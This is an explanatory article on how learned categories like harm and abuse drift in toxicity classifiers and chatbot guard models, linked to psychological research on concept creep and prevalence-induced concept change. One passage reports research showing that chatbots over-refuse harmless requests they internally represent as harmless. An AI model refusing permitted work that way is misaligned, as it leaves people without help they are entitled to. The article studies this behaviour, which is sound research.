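# Drift in learned categories such as harm, victim and violence after an AI system is deployed

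## What it means for a learned category to drift

Many AI systems sort text by whether it is harmful, hateful, violent or abusive. Newspapers and forums use them to hold back comments, and companies that run chatbots use them to decide which requests to answer. These categories are normative, meaning that applying them carries a moral verdict. Calling a message abusive, for example, also says that something is wrong with it. A system learns such a category from examples rather than from a complete written rule, and in effect it learns a boundary between the cases it includes and the cases it leaves out.

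The boundary of a learned category can move after a system is released. A forum's filter may block a joke this year that it let through last year, or let through an insult that it used to block. This is usually called drift, a term that can refer to a change in the filter, in the messages people write, or in the standards of the people who judge those messages. These different changes are easy to confuse because any of them can raise or lower the most visible number, the share of messages that the system flags.

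### From labelled examples to a yes or no

Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) give a well-documented example of how a system learns such a category. In *Ex Machina*, they set out to find personal attacks among 63 million comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowd workers labelled about 116,000 of these comments by answering whether each one contained a personal attack or harassment. At least ten workers judged each comment, and its label was the fraction who said yes, so a comment with seven yeses out of ten was labelled 0.7. The researchers then trained a fairly simple model on these labels to predict, as a score between 0 and 1, what fraction of workers would call a new comment an attack.

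The researchers converted the model's scores into yes-or-no labels by counting any score above 0.425 as a yes. At that threshold, false alarms offset missed attacks, so the total number of flags is about right. But by the workers' majority vote, 37% of the flagged comments were not attacks, and the model missed 37% of the comments that were. A moderator who wanted to miss fewer attacks would choose a lower threshold, which would widen the category without changing the model.

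The score's meaning depends on the labels used to train the model. If the researchers had trained it only on majority votes, a score of 0.6 would represent the probability that most workers say yes, instead of the share who do. In either case, the score doesn't measure how bad the comment is.

### Classifiers, guard models and refusals

Today's toxicity classifiers, which score how rude, hateful or abusive a text is, are related to the earlier Wikipedia model. The best known is Perspective, from Google's Jigsaw unit. Perspective will close after 2026, according to a notice in the forum thread *Discourse Google Perspective API*. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment partly by its effect, as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave the discussion. In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen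 and colleagues (2022) trained a version on 38 million human-labelled records. Each site sets its own threshold for the score. The default is 0.8 in the comment software documented in Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*. If a comment scores above the threshold, the software prompts the writer to reconsider, and if the revised comment still scores too high, it goes to a moderator.

A guard model does similar work for a chatbot, screening what users type and what the chatbot replies. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, built one at Meta from a general language model and 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. Its input includes a written list of forbidden categories, such as "violence and hate" and "criminal planning". Its output begins with the word "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that first word serves as the score. During training, the researchers sometimes deleted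 the category that an example violated from the list and changed the example's label to "safe". This taught the model to apply whatever list it receives, so an operator can change what counts as unsafe by editing the list. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, describes OpenAI's guard model as also judging content by rules that the user writes.

The chatbot also has a category of harm. Refusal training, further training that teaches a language model to decline harmful requests, disposes it to answer some requests and refuse others. An outsider sees only these answers and refusals, not a list, score or threshold.

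Refusals are indirect evidence about the category, because a model can represent a request as harmless and still refuse it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested for this in versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They recorded each model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text, at the end of the user's request and again after the fixed formatting markers that follow it. At the end of the request, the states clustered by whether the request was harmful, and harmless requests that the model went on to refuse were closer to the other harmless requests. After the markers, the states clustered by whether the model refused, so these requests were grouped with the other refused ones. Refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal, and in these cases the error seems to arise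 after the model has correctly represented the request as harmless.

Zhao and colleagues also intervened on the model's hidden states. They added a question to a harmless request, asking whether it could cause harm, and the model was to answer "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the hidden states in the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing them in the direction associated with refusal mostly left it at "No". This second result is weaker than it looks, because "No" is also a word of refusal. In the discussion under the online post of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader questioned whether answering "No" counts as refusing, and the researchers replied that the direction may do little more than bring out refusal words. But the clustering does not depend on that test, and *HARC* (2026) reports a separation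 between harmfulness and refusal in five model families. So when a chatbot begins to refuse more, its category of harm may have widened, or it may have become more likely to refuse requests that it judges just as harmful as before.

### Three kinds of shift, and a change in the system

Machine learning has a standard vocabulary for change in the world around a model. X is the input, here a message, and Y is its correct label. P(X) describes how often each message arrives, P(Y) is the share of messages that belong to the category, and P(Y|X) is the probability that a given message belongs. For a normative category, P(Y|X) can be read as the share of raters who apply the label, so if seven of ten raters call a message abusive, it is 0.7.

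The joint distribution of messages and labels splits in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses this split to distinguish kinds of shift. In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not, so different messages arrive but each would get the same label as before. In label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) does not, so abuse becomes more or less common, but abusive and harmless messages each look the same as before. In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes, so the correct label for the same message changes.

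Researchers use different names for these shifts. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) lists "prior probability shift", "target shift" and several other names for label shift alone. *No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022), a study of comment moderation at a German newspaper, groups covariate and label shift as "virtual" drift and calls concept shift "real" drift. It counts a manager's decision to raise the bar for restricting comments as real drift, which makes sense if the correct label is whatever the moderators decide. A change to the model or its threshold is separate, because it can happen without any change in these probabilities.

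The share of messages that a classifier flags shows why the separation is useful. If s(x) is the score of message x and t is the threshold, then

flag rate = the sum of P(x) over all messages x with s(x) > t.

A fixed classifier's flag rate depends on which messages arrive, the scores it gives them and the threshold. It does not depend on P(Y|X), the probability that people would consider a given message abusive. A change in what people consider abusive therefore doesn't affect the flag rate until someone retrains the classifier or resets the threshold.

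### Ten messages, four reasons for more flags

Suppose a forum runs a toxicity classifier, with a threshold of 0.60, on messages its users have reported. To keep the arithmetic easy, suppose also that only ten different messages ever arrive, each ten times on an ordinary day. Each message's label is the majority view of the forum's raters.

| Message | Score | Raters' label | Copies, ordinary day | Copies, exam week | Copies, during a feud |
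|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks, that fixed it. | 0.03 | harmless | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| The bus was late again. | 0.02 | harmless | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Your numbers are out of date. | 0.12 | harmless | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Nobody asked you. | 0.38 | harmless | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Okay, grandpa. | 0.46 | harmless | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| I am going to murder this exam. | 0.71 | harmless | 10 | 20 | 8 |
| You are an idiot. | 0.78 | abusive | 10 | 10 | 13 |
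| Shut up, you worthless clown. | 0.86 | abusive | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| People like you are vermin. | 0.91 | abusive | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| I will find you and hurt you. | 0.97 | abusive | 10 | 10 | 13 |

On an ordinary day the classifier flags 50 of every 100 messages. Forty of those are abusive, and the other ten are the joke about the exam, which it flags by mistake.

Covariate shift occurs during exam week. The joke appears twice as often, and the raters would label every message as before. Abuse still makes up 40 messages in 100, but the flag rate rises to 60%, and all the additional flags are mistakes.

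A feud between two groups of users causes label shift on the forum. Abuse rises from 40 to 52 messages in 100, while the mix of messages within each class stays the same. The classifier flags those 52 and eight copies of the joke, so the flag rate is again 60%, but this time the increase reflects real abuse. Since each message here has one fixed label, P(Y|X) has not changed either, so the feud also fits the definition of covariate shift. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a textbook chapter, notes that the two can coincide when labels are deterministic. The feud differs from exam week because the share of abuse rose.

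Suppose the usual mix of messages returns but opinion changes. Three raters in ten used to consider "Okay, grandpa" abusive, as a jibe at someone's age, and now seven in ten do. This is concept shift. At first the flag rate stays at 50%, and out of every 100 messages the classifier misses ten that the raters now call abusive. Dive into Deep Learning gives an extreme example in which the label for all cats changes to "dog" overnight while the same pictures keep arriving, so nothing in the unlabelled pictures reveals the change. Once the forum gathers new labels and retrains the classifier, the score of "Okay, grandpa" rises above 0.60 and the flag rate reaches 60%.

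The last case returns to the ordinary day and the old opinions, but a manager lowers the threshold from 0.60 to 0.45. "Okay, grandpa", at 0.46, is now over the line, and the flag rate is 60% again. Real systems also have adjustable thresholds. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guard for Bangla-language chatbots, uses one model with two thresholds for calling a prompt unsafe, 0.43 for its experiments and 0.35 for deployments that want to catch more. Retraining can also move the boundary without any change of opinion. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) found that doubling the proportion of safe examples in the training data made a guard model more permissive, so that some borderline cases went from unsafe to safe. But the report then calls the models trained with extra safe examples "strict", which contradicts the stated direction, so the finding that the ratio affects borderline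 cases is more reliable than the direction of the effect.

The retrained classifier and the one with the lower threshold flag exactly the same messages. By the raters' current standard, the retrained classifier is right about "Okay, grandpa" and the other is wrong. Nobody could learn this from the flags alone, so detecting drift requires fresh human judgments as well as the system's output.

### Widening and narrowing

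A category widens when its boundary moves to include more of a fixed set of cases, and narrows when it moves to include fewer. In exam week and during the feud, the flag rate rose but the boundary did not move, so no category widened. Lowering the threshold widened the classifier's category by one message. When opinion changed, the raters' category widened first, and the classifier's came to match it only after retraining. Raising the threshold would narrow the classifier's category. At 0.75 it would stop flagging the exam joke, as the raters would prefer. At 0.80 it would also stop flagging "You are an idiot", which the raters would still want flagged.

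A category can widen in two directions, which psychologists named in their work on how human concepts of harm expand. Horizontal expansion takes in new kinds of case, as when an operator adds self-harm to a guard model's list. Vertical expansion takes in milder cases of a kind already covered. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates vertical expansion with about 4,000 prompts and responses sorted into five tiers of severity, from benign to extreme. A loose policy counts only the top two tiers as unsafe, a moderate policy adds the middle tier, and a strict policy counts everything above benign. Counting "Okay, grandpa" as abuse could be either kind of expansion. It is horizontal if the forum had never treated age as a ground for abuse, and vertical if the forum had already banned harsher insults about age.

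Adjusting thresholds is a poor way to handle vertical moves. Ding and colleagues gave existing guard models a separate threshold for each policy, but Qwen3Guard's F1 score on prompts, a measure that combines misses and false alarms, was still 19.2% lower on its worst policy than on its best. This is probably because a model trained on safe and unsafe labels learns how confident to be in a verdict, and confidence is a poor measure of severity.

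### Why harm is harder than cats or spam

Normative categories such as harm often lack a label to check a classifier's decisions against, especially near the category's boundary, where drift happens. By contrast, if an image classifier starts labeling foxes as cats, anyone can see the error by looking at the pictures. Spam is somewhat less clear, but the recipient can usually say whether they wanted the message.

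Wulczyn and colleagues measured agreement among their crowd workers at 0.45, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and argued that a comment may have no single true class. Written rules only partly resolve such disagreement. The Qwen Team's guard model has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on whose policy applies. In their survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) cite work in which people agreed only moderately about implicitly toxic statements. People presumably agree much more about open threats of violence, so not every label is open to dispute.

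Some of the disagreement between raters is linked to their backgrounds. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people and found that those who had experienced harassment, young adults and people who identify as LGBTQ+ were more likely to call a random online comment toxic. A forum that recruits different raters can therefore get different labels for the same messages even if nobody has changed their mind. A measurement could show that raters' label for "Okay, grandpa" changed from harmless to abusive, and even that their labels changed before the classifier's did. Whether the earlier raters were callous or the later ones too quick to take offence is a moral question, and more labels of the same kind would not answer it.

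## How human concepts of harm widen and reach the training labels

A classifier learns what counts as harm from people's labels, and people's concepts of harm have changed over the past half-century. In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam named the gradual widening of harm-related concepts "concept creep". *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) summarises his case studies, which covered abuse, addiction, bullying, mental disorder, prejudice and trauma.

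The concept of bullying expanded both horizontally and vertically. In the 1970s psychologists used the word for aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone with less power. Horizontal expansion added aggression among adults at work, online harassment, and shunning. Vertical expansion added milder behaviour, such as acts that are unintentional, happen only once, or target someone of equal or greater power.

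Most of the other concepts have widened in similar ways. *Semantic changes in harm-related concepts in English* (Vylomova and Haslam, 2021) reports that forty years ago psychologists reserved "trauma" for life-threatening events that a person had gone through, and that they now also apply it to stressful events experienced only indirectly. Prejudice once meant open hostility towards ethnic or racial groups, but now it can be unconscious or condescending. *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention* adds, citing Haslam, that "abuse" came to include emotional abuse and neglect, and that the victim's own perception became decisive in judging whether bullying had occurred.

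Mental disorder is a less clear case. Haslam and his co-authors cite a meta-analysis of studies that diagnosed the same people under successive editions of the DSM, American psychiatry's diagnostic manual. It found no general loosening of the criteria between 1980 and 2013, although some diagnoses did widen, including attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and autism. This is unusually good evidence because the people stayed the same and only the criteria changed. But it concerns vertical expansion, and the manual also expanded horizontally by adding new kinds of disorder.

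Haslam proposed that these concepts widened partly because Western culture became more preoccupied with vulnerability and risk, and partly because the rights movements of the 1960s made people less willing to tolerate mistreatment. He also pointed to a liberal moral agenda, and suggested that as serious violence declined, people may have begun applying the concepts to milder cases. Later experiments on rarity tested this last idea. A study of Google Books from 1900 to 2007 fits the cultural explanation, since the language of harm was the only one of five kinds of moral language to rise steeply from about 1980. But the timing doesn't show which of the proposed causes was responsible. Haslam expected wider concepts to bring help to people whose suffering others had ignored, but thought they might also trivialise severe harm or restrict what people feel able to say.

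### Why these categories widen together

People who define bullying broadly also tend to define trauma, prejudice and mental disorder broadly. Something about harm itself seems to connect these concepts, since Haslam and colleagues report that a general habit of using words loosely does not explain the pattern.

*The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (Schein and Gray, 2018) offers one explanation. It defines harm as something people perceive when an intentional agent causes damage to a vulnerable patient, the one who suffers it. The paper gives an example with an invented verb: "The man intentionally gished the little girl, who cried." Readers judge that the man did something immoral without knowing what gishing is, apparently because the sentence has an agent and a victim.

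On this theory, widening the concept of harm means recognizing more victims and more offenders. Once people count neglect as abuse, the neglected child becomes a victim and the parent an offender, even if the parent never hit the child. Niemi and Young (2016) likewise note that calling an event abuse, bullying or prejudice usually depends on identifying an offender and a victim. Each part of the template can also expand separately. People may come to see animals or future generations as patients, corporations as agents, and mental suffering as damage.

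Schein and Gray (2016), in *Moralization and Harmification*, add a feedback loop in which an act that seems harmful comes to seem wrong, which then makes it seem more harmful. They think this loop explains why harm and immorality widened together, as with smoking, and why harm spreads from one concept to related ones.

The loop should make narrowing rare, but it does happen. For example, many people stopped regarding same-sex marriage as harmful. Schein and Gray argue that campaigners succeeded by drawing attention to a competing harm, the suffering of gay people whom the law kept from marrying. They also argue that secularisation removed whole classes of harm, such as damage to the soul. These explanations are plausible, but they make the theory hard to test. Almost any history would fit it if widening counts as evidence of the loop and narrowing counts as evidence of a stronger loop in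 the opposite direction.

Other psychologists think that people often condemn an act first and look for harm afterwards to justify themselves. Schein and Gray disagree, citing experiments in which people intuitively saw suffering in acts that researchers had considered harmless. The dispute matters less for a classifier than for psychology, because in either case people who come to disapprove of something will probably label more of it harmful.

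### Measuring breadth in text

Haslam's case studies relied on his reading of the literature, so he and his colleagues looked for a measure that did not depend on anyone's choice of examples. In *Evaluation of Semantic Change of Harm-Related Concepts in Psychology*, Vylomova, Murphy and Haslam (2019) applied two language models to abstracts from psychology journals and found that several concepts had broadened. "Addiction" had widened from substance dependence to include psychological compulsions, and "bullying" had become more closely connected with victims and had extended to workplaces.

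Vylomova and Haslam then compared the language of psychology with ordinary American English. Their psychology collection held 825,628 abstracts after cleaning, all published between 1970 and 2017. The general collection held 253,597 texts from the same years, including fiction, newspapers, magazines and television scripts.

Their measure rests on word vectors. A model gives each word a list of numbers and adjusts the lists until words that occur in similar surroundings have similar ones. To represent a single use of "bullying", the researchers averaged the vectors of the words near it, up to nine on each side. They did this for about 50 sentences from each decade and compared every pair of uses by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Breadth can then be written as

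breadth = the average of 1 − cos(u, v) over all pairs of uses u and v.

Fifty sentences make 1,225 pairs, and the researchers repeated the sampling ten times to reduce noise. A word that always appears in the same sort of sentence scores low, and one that appears in very different sentences scores high. The five concepts they studied behaved differently:

| Concept | Psychology abstracts | General American English |
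|---|---|---|
| Addiction | Broadened gradually from the 1970s | Broadened slightly after the 1990s |
| Bullying | Broadened into the 2000s, narrowed in the 2010s | Little change |
| Harassment | Broadened sharply into the 1990s, then stable | Broadened in the 2000s |
| Prejudice | Narrowed in the 2010s | Continued to broaden |
| Trauma | Already broad, broadened slightly | Unclear, with few uses before the 1990s |

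Overall, Vylomova and Haslam concluded that addiction, bullying and harassment had broadened since the 1990s, while trauma and prejudice had stayed fairly static. The changes were clearer in psychology than in general English. By the 2010s, for example, the words closest to "addiction" in psychology abstracts included "internet" and "gaming", but in general English they were still words such as "heroin", "opioid" and "rehab". This difference matters for classifiers because companies often recruit raters from the general public. The results only partly support Haslam's earlier suggestion that wider concepts spread from academic psychology into public use.

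The measure can also show broadening in words unrelated to harm. *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (Baes, Haslam and Vylomova, 2024) used a newer model that represents whole sentences to track "mental health", "mental illness" and, as a control, the neutral word "perception". All three broadened in psychology. In general English, "perception" broadened and "mental health" narrowed. Some of the broadening in psychology may therefore reflect a field that writes about more varied subjects. The trends were mostly stronger for the two mental health terms than for "perception", so the broadening seen in the control does not account for all of theirs.

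Even a real rise in a word's breadth doesn't necessarily mean that its boundary has moved. If newspapers begin to mention bullying in film reviews and court reports as well as school news, the word appears in more varied contexts, but readers could still agree with readers of thirty years ago about which acts are bullying.

### Whether the concepts became milder

Breadth captures horizontal expansion. For vertical expansion, researchers ask whether a word has come to appear among emotionally milder words. They use published ratings of 13,915 English words by 1,827 people in the United States, who scored how happy (valence) and how agitated (arousal) each word made them feel, on scales from 1 to 9. Xiao, Baes and colleagues (2023), in *Have the concepts of ‘anxiety’ and ‘depression’ been normalized or pathologized?*, combine the two ratings into a severity score:

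severity = (10 − valence) + arousal.

The score runs from 2 for a happy, calm word to 18 for an unhappy, agitating one. For each year, the researchers average the scores of the words within five places of the target word. If people have begun to apply the target word to milder experiences, the average should fall.

Baes, Vylomova and colleagues (2023), in *The semantic inflation of "trauma" in psychology*, found that psychology abstracts used "trauma" in less severe contexts over time, possibly because authors were using the word more often. Xiao and colleagues expected the same for "anxiety" and "depression", but severity rose for both words in psychology and in general English.

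In psychology the reason seems to be clinical language. Words near "anxiety" had an average severity score of 7.9, while "disorder" scored 10.1 and "symptom" 9.8, and both became more common near it. This counts against the simple explanation that "anxiety" came to mean everyday worry. But the score can't distinguish between people applying the word to worse cases and people describing mild cases in medical terms. An article that treats ordinary worry as a symptom would raise the score even though the concept of a disorder had widened.

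Baes, Haslam and Vylomova counted how often writers put words such as "severe" or "serious" before "mental illness". If writers add these words more often over time, the unmodified term may have become milder. The practice grew and then declined in psychology, and showed no trend in general English. So the evidence for vertical expansion is mixed, and trauma is the best-supported case.

### Broad concepts on the left and the right

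Most of the concepts in this research matter especially to liberals, so creep may seem to occur mainly on the political left. In *Do Concepts Creep to the Left and the Right?*, Harper, Purser and Baguley added three concepts that they expected to matter more to conservatives: sexual deviance, terrorism and personal responsibility. They asked 592 people in Britain and 621 in the United States to rate, from 0 to 100, how well various examples represented each concept.

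In both countries, people with stronger political convictions tended to have broader concepts on their own side's topics. American liberals gave examples of racism a median rating of 90.6 as prejudice, compared with 64.8 among conservatives. When participants rated examples of disruptive activism as terrorism, such as protesters occupying a museum, the median was 30.4 among liberals and 60.8 among conservatives. Contrary to this pattern, more liberal participants had a narrower concept of trauma when the person had only heard about an event or had suffered a common misfortune.

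Harper and colleagues note that they compared different people at about the same time, so they did not observe concepts widening. Their results are more direct evidence about labelling. A group of raters that leans left may define prejudice broadly, and one that leans right may do the same for terrorism.

### From guidelines to a trained model

A wider concept can enter a classifier through the guidelines that tell raters what to look for, through the raters' own judgment, and through how a company combines their labels and trains on them. All three routes are plausible, but there is no direct evidence that concept creep has reached classifiers through them. The corpus studies measured words in published text, and nobody seems to have given the same comments and instructions to comparable raters many years apart to see whether the later raters applied toxicity or hate speech labels more broadly.

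Guidelines are the most visible route because they are written down. For *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, Sang and Stanton (2021) collected 98 definitions of hate speech from research, law and online platforms. Twitter's definition at the time listed age as a protected characteristic, while Facebook's did not. An attack on someone for being old could therefore count as hate speech under Twitter's rules but not Facebook's. Adding age to a platform's list would widen its category at once, whatever the raters thought.

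The people who write such rules may also have adopted wider concepts. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue that this happened to "safety" in AI. They compare the definition used in safety science, the study of how to prevent accidents, with how people now discuss AI. They argue that the concept has widened horizontally to include systemic injustice and existential risk, and vertically to include less severe problems, such as those affecting mental wellbeing. They analyse how people use the word, so this does not establish that any company's labelling guidelines changed as a result.

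Raters then interpret the guidelines, and they can disagree even when given a written definition. Sang and Stanton cite an experiment in which researchers showed raters Twitter's definition of hateful conduct. The raters' opinions moved partly towards the definition, but their agreement was only 0.29 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.45 among the crowd workers who labelled Wikipedia comments. A separate study found agreement of only 0.46 between two professional moderators, so experience does not ensure agreement either.

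Raters' attitudes also affect how they label. Sang and Stanton review research showing that people with more prejudice against Black people were less likely to see speech attacking Black people as a hate crime, and more likely to defend it as free speech. In Sang and Stanton's own survey of 170 raters, labelling differed with age and personality. If an organisation changes where it recruits raters, the differences between its old and new datasets can therefore look like concept creep.

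Aggregation, which combines several raters' answers into one label, can exaggerate or hide a change in opinion. Suppose a company labels messages by majority vote among five raters chosen at random, and 40% of the people it might recruit would call a certain message abusive. The majority will call it abusive about 32% of the time. If the share rises to 60%, the majority will do so about 68% of the time, so a change of 20 percentage points in opinion becomes a change of about 37 points in the labels. When few people object to a message, majority voting can shrink the change instead. If the share who would call it abusive rises from 10% to 20%, the chance that a majority will agree rises only from about 1% to 6%. Using the fraction of raters who said yes, as the Wikipedia researchers did, avoids both distortions.

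Training adds a delay because old labels keep affecting the model until someone removes them or collects enough new ones to outweigh them. Suppose half the labels for messages like "Okay, grandpa" date from a time when three raters in ten called them abusive, and half from a time when seven in ten did. A model trained to predict the share of raters who call a message abusive will predict about 0.5 for these messages, which matches neither period.

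Wider usage might also reach a model through its general training text rather than through labels. Guard models such as Llama Guard begin as general language models, which have learned from text how people use words like "abuse" and "violence". The word vectors in the corpus studies picked up changes in usage from text alone, so a guard model may do so too. Those studies did not test whether such changes affect what a moderation system flags.

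### Raters who change while they work

The changes described so far take years or decades, but a rater's standard can also shift within a morning. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7% of the cases without cancer early in the morning but only 71.7% late in the morning. If the cases were comparable, the radiologists' category of "suspicious" had widened.

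Mou and colleagues also reanalysed a project in which people sorted simple photographs into categories such as cat and truck. They found nine people who passed the project's attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session. Drift can therefore occur even in an easy task, though these cases don't establish how common it is. There is less evidence for moral categories. For hate speech, Mou and colleagues used simulated raters and programmed the drift themselves.

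Annotators' judgments can also drift between batches of work. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers marked uses of a common phrase in scientific papers as annoying or legitimate, in two batches on different days. The second batch came mainly from recent papers, but they kept some older examples in it because the share of a category in a sample can affect how readily people apply it. This was a sensible precaution, but it does not show how much the judgments would have shifted without the older examples.

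Raters may also revise their standard because of what they read. Researchers who study the grading of chatbot answers call this criteria drift. A rater might begin by counting insults about intelligence as abusive, then read "Okay, grandpa" and decide that insults about age should count as well. Unlike a tired rater, this one has a reason for the change and might defend the new standard as better. But unless the rater relabels the earlier messages, the training data will contain both standards, and the model will learn a mixture of them.

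## What happens to a category when its clear cases become rare

A rater's standard can also depend on how often clear cases appear. Psychologists have tested this in the laboratory, partly to explain the concept creep that Haslam described. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) found that people began to count more borderline cases as members of a category when clear members became rare. Later experiments showed that feedback can reverse this prevalence-induced concept change, so that people count fewer borderline cases as members. A machine trained to make as few mistakes as possible should usually do the same.

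### Dots, faces and research proposals

In their first study, Levari and colleagues showed Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue half of the spectrum throughout. For the other group, that share was 50% for the first 200 dots, then fell in steps to 6% by the 351st dot and stayed there.

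The researchers compared how often the students called each shade blue among the first 200 dots and among the last 200. The first group's answers hardly changed. The group that saw fewer blue dots began to call some purplish shades blue that it had earlier called not blue. The shades were the same, so the category had widened. Six more studies varied the procedure:

| Study | Participants analysed | Judgment | Share of clear cases | What was new | Category |
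|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | Is the dot blue? | 50% to 6% | | Widened |
| 2 | 39 | Is the dot blue? | 50% to 6% | A warning that blue dots would become rarer | Widened |
| 3 | 91 | Is the dot blue? | 50% to 6% | A request to be consistent, for some with a bonus | Widened |
| 4 | 37 | Is the dot blue? | 50% to 6% | A sudden fall for some participants | Widened |
| 5 | 22 | Is the dot blue? | 6% to 50% | A rise instead of a fall | Narrowed |
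| 6 | 48 | Is this person a threat? | 50% to 6% | Computer-generated faces | Widened |
| 7 | 84 | Should this study go ahead? | 33% to 4% | Written research proposals | Widened |

In the third study, asking students to answer consistently did not reduce the shift, which was somewhat larger by the researchers' measure than without the request. Adding a bonus made the shift smaller but did not remove it. The bonus was only $10 for the five most consistent participants, so a larger one might have worked better.

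The seventh study is the closest to content moderation because students made moral judgments about texts. They acted as members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals for experiments. The researchers had used other people's ratings to sort the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give participants a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a remedy for itching. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

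All seven studies used students at one university and lasted a single session, so they can't show that the same process widened concepts such as bullying over several decades. They are more informative about raters, who also work through a long queue of cases. The fifth study suggests that a category can also narrow when its clear cases become more common. If abuse surges on a platform, its raters may begin to let through insults they would have flagged before.

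### Feedback can reverse the effect

Older research on rare targets had found the opposite. When guns and knives became rare in simulated airport baggage, for example, people missed a larger share of them and became less willing to report an ambiguous object. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and it effectively narrows the category.

Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) suspected that the effect of rarity depended on whether people learned if their answers were correct. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, 51 participants with usable data judged coloured dots both with and without feedback, as the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue once blue dots were rare. With feedback after every answer, they called fewer of them blue. A second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes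 gave similar results, except that people who had done the feedback round first did not widen the category in the round without feedback. They seemed to carry over the stricter standard.

Lyu and colleagues attribute the reversal to what people can keep track of. Without feedback, people notice that they are answering "no" more and more often. They may suspect that they have become too strict and compensate by answering "yes" to doubtful cases. With feedback, they notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, because there are many more chances to make one, and they become more cautious.

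Experiments on visual search broadly support this account. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People were much more reluctant to report rare targets, especially when they received feedback after every trial. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can be a sign of publication bias, so the true effect may be smaller than the average. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), people searched for a letter T among Ls. When Ts were rare, people missed more of them if they received feedback. Without feedback, they did not miss more, but they reported more Ts that were not there.

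### How well the finding has held up

The result for colours is fairly secure. Besides the study by Lyu and colleagues, *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports replicating it in two experiments. Devine, Neumann and colleagues found in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults* that the effect was weaker in older adults than in younger ones, for both colours and ethical judgments. This may be partly because older adults tended to repeat their previous answer.

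Results have been weaker with medical images. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked 25 novices and 21 people with medical laboratory experience to pick out abnormal blood cells. When the share of abnormal cells dropped from 50% to 20%, both groups became stricter about calling a cell abnormal if they received feedback, but neither changed significantly without it. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, found that the category widened slightly without feedback, but the change was not statistically significant.

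Lyu and colleagues (2025) also review earlier experiments and conclude that widening is less consistent than the low-prevalence effect. Widening is most reliable when people get no feedback, do not know how common the category is, and have no clear standard for what belongs in it. Raters who label abusive comments often work under all three conditions, so the experiments on colours and ethics are probably a better guide to their behaviour than the ones on blood cells.

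The evidence on body size is harder to interpret. A 2022 study asked 419 young women to judge whether computer-generated bodies were overweight. As thin bodies became more common, the women became more likely to judge ambiguous bodies overweight. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that repeats published psychology experiments, ran the study again with 201 women and found no significant effect.

Clearer Thinking traced the failure to a flaw in the original design, which put the truly ambiguous bodies in the "overweight" group. That group became rare, so participants hardly saw the images that mattered most. One such body appeared only 51 times in the last 20,000 images of the replication's changing condition. Women in that condition judged it overweight 16% of the time, compared with 11% in the stable condition. The difference is in the predicted direction but rests on very few judgments. Because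 both studies had this flaw, neither result is strong evidence.

In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor (2025) write that the effect does not appear in men's judgments of body size, and they take this as a sign that it depends on social expectations. But according to its title, the study they cite found that young men's judgments did shift when the prevalence of muscular bodies changed, though not when the prevalence of thin bodies did.

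### Why a borderline case can look different

A leading explanation is range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci developed in the 1960s. It holds that people judge a case partly by its position between the lowest and highest cases they have seen, and partly by its rank among them. In a simple form,

judgment = w × (position in the range) + (1 − w) × (share of cases ranked below it),

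where w is the weight a person gives to the range.

Suppose dots run from 0 (very purple) to 1 (very blue). A person averages each dot's position in that range with the share of dots that are less blue, and calls the dot blue if the average is above 0.5. When both halves of the spectrum are equally common, 45% of dots are less blue than a slightly purple dot at 0.45, so the average is 0.45 and the person calls it not blue. When only 6% of dots come from the blue half, about 85% are less blue than the same dot. Its position is still 0.45, but the average rises to about 0.65 and the person calls it blue.

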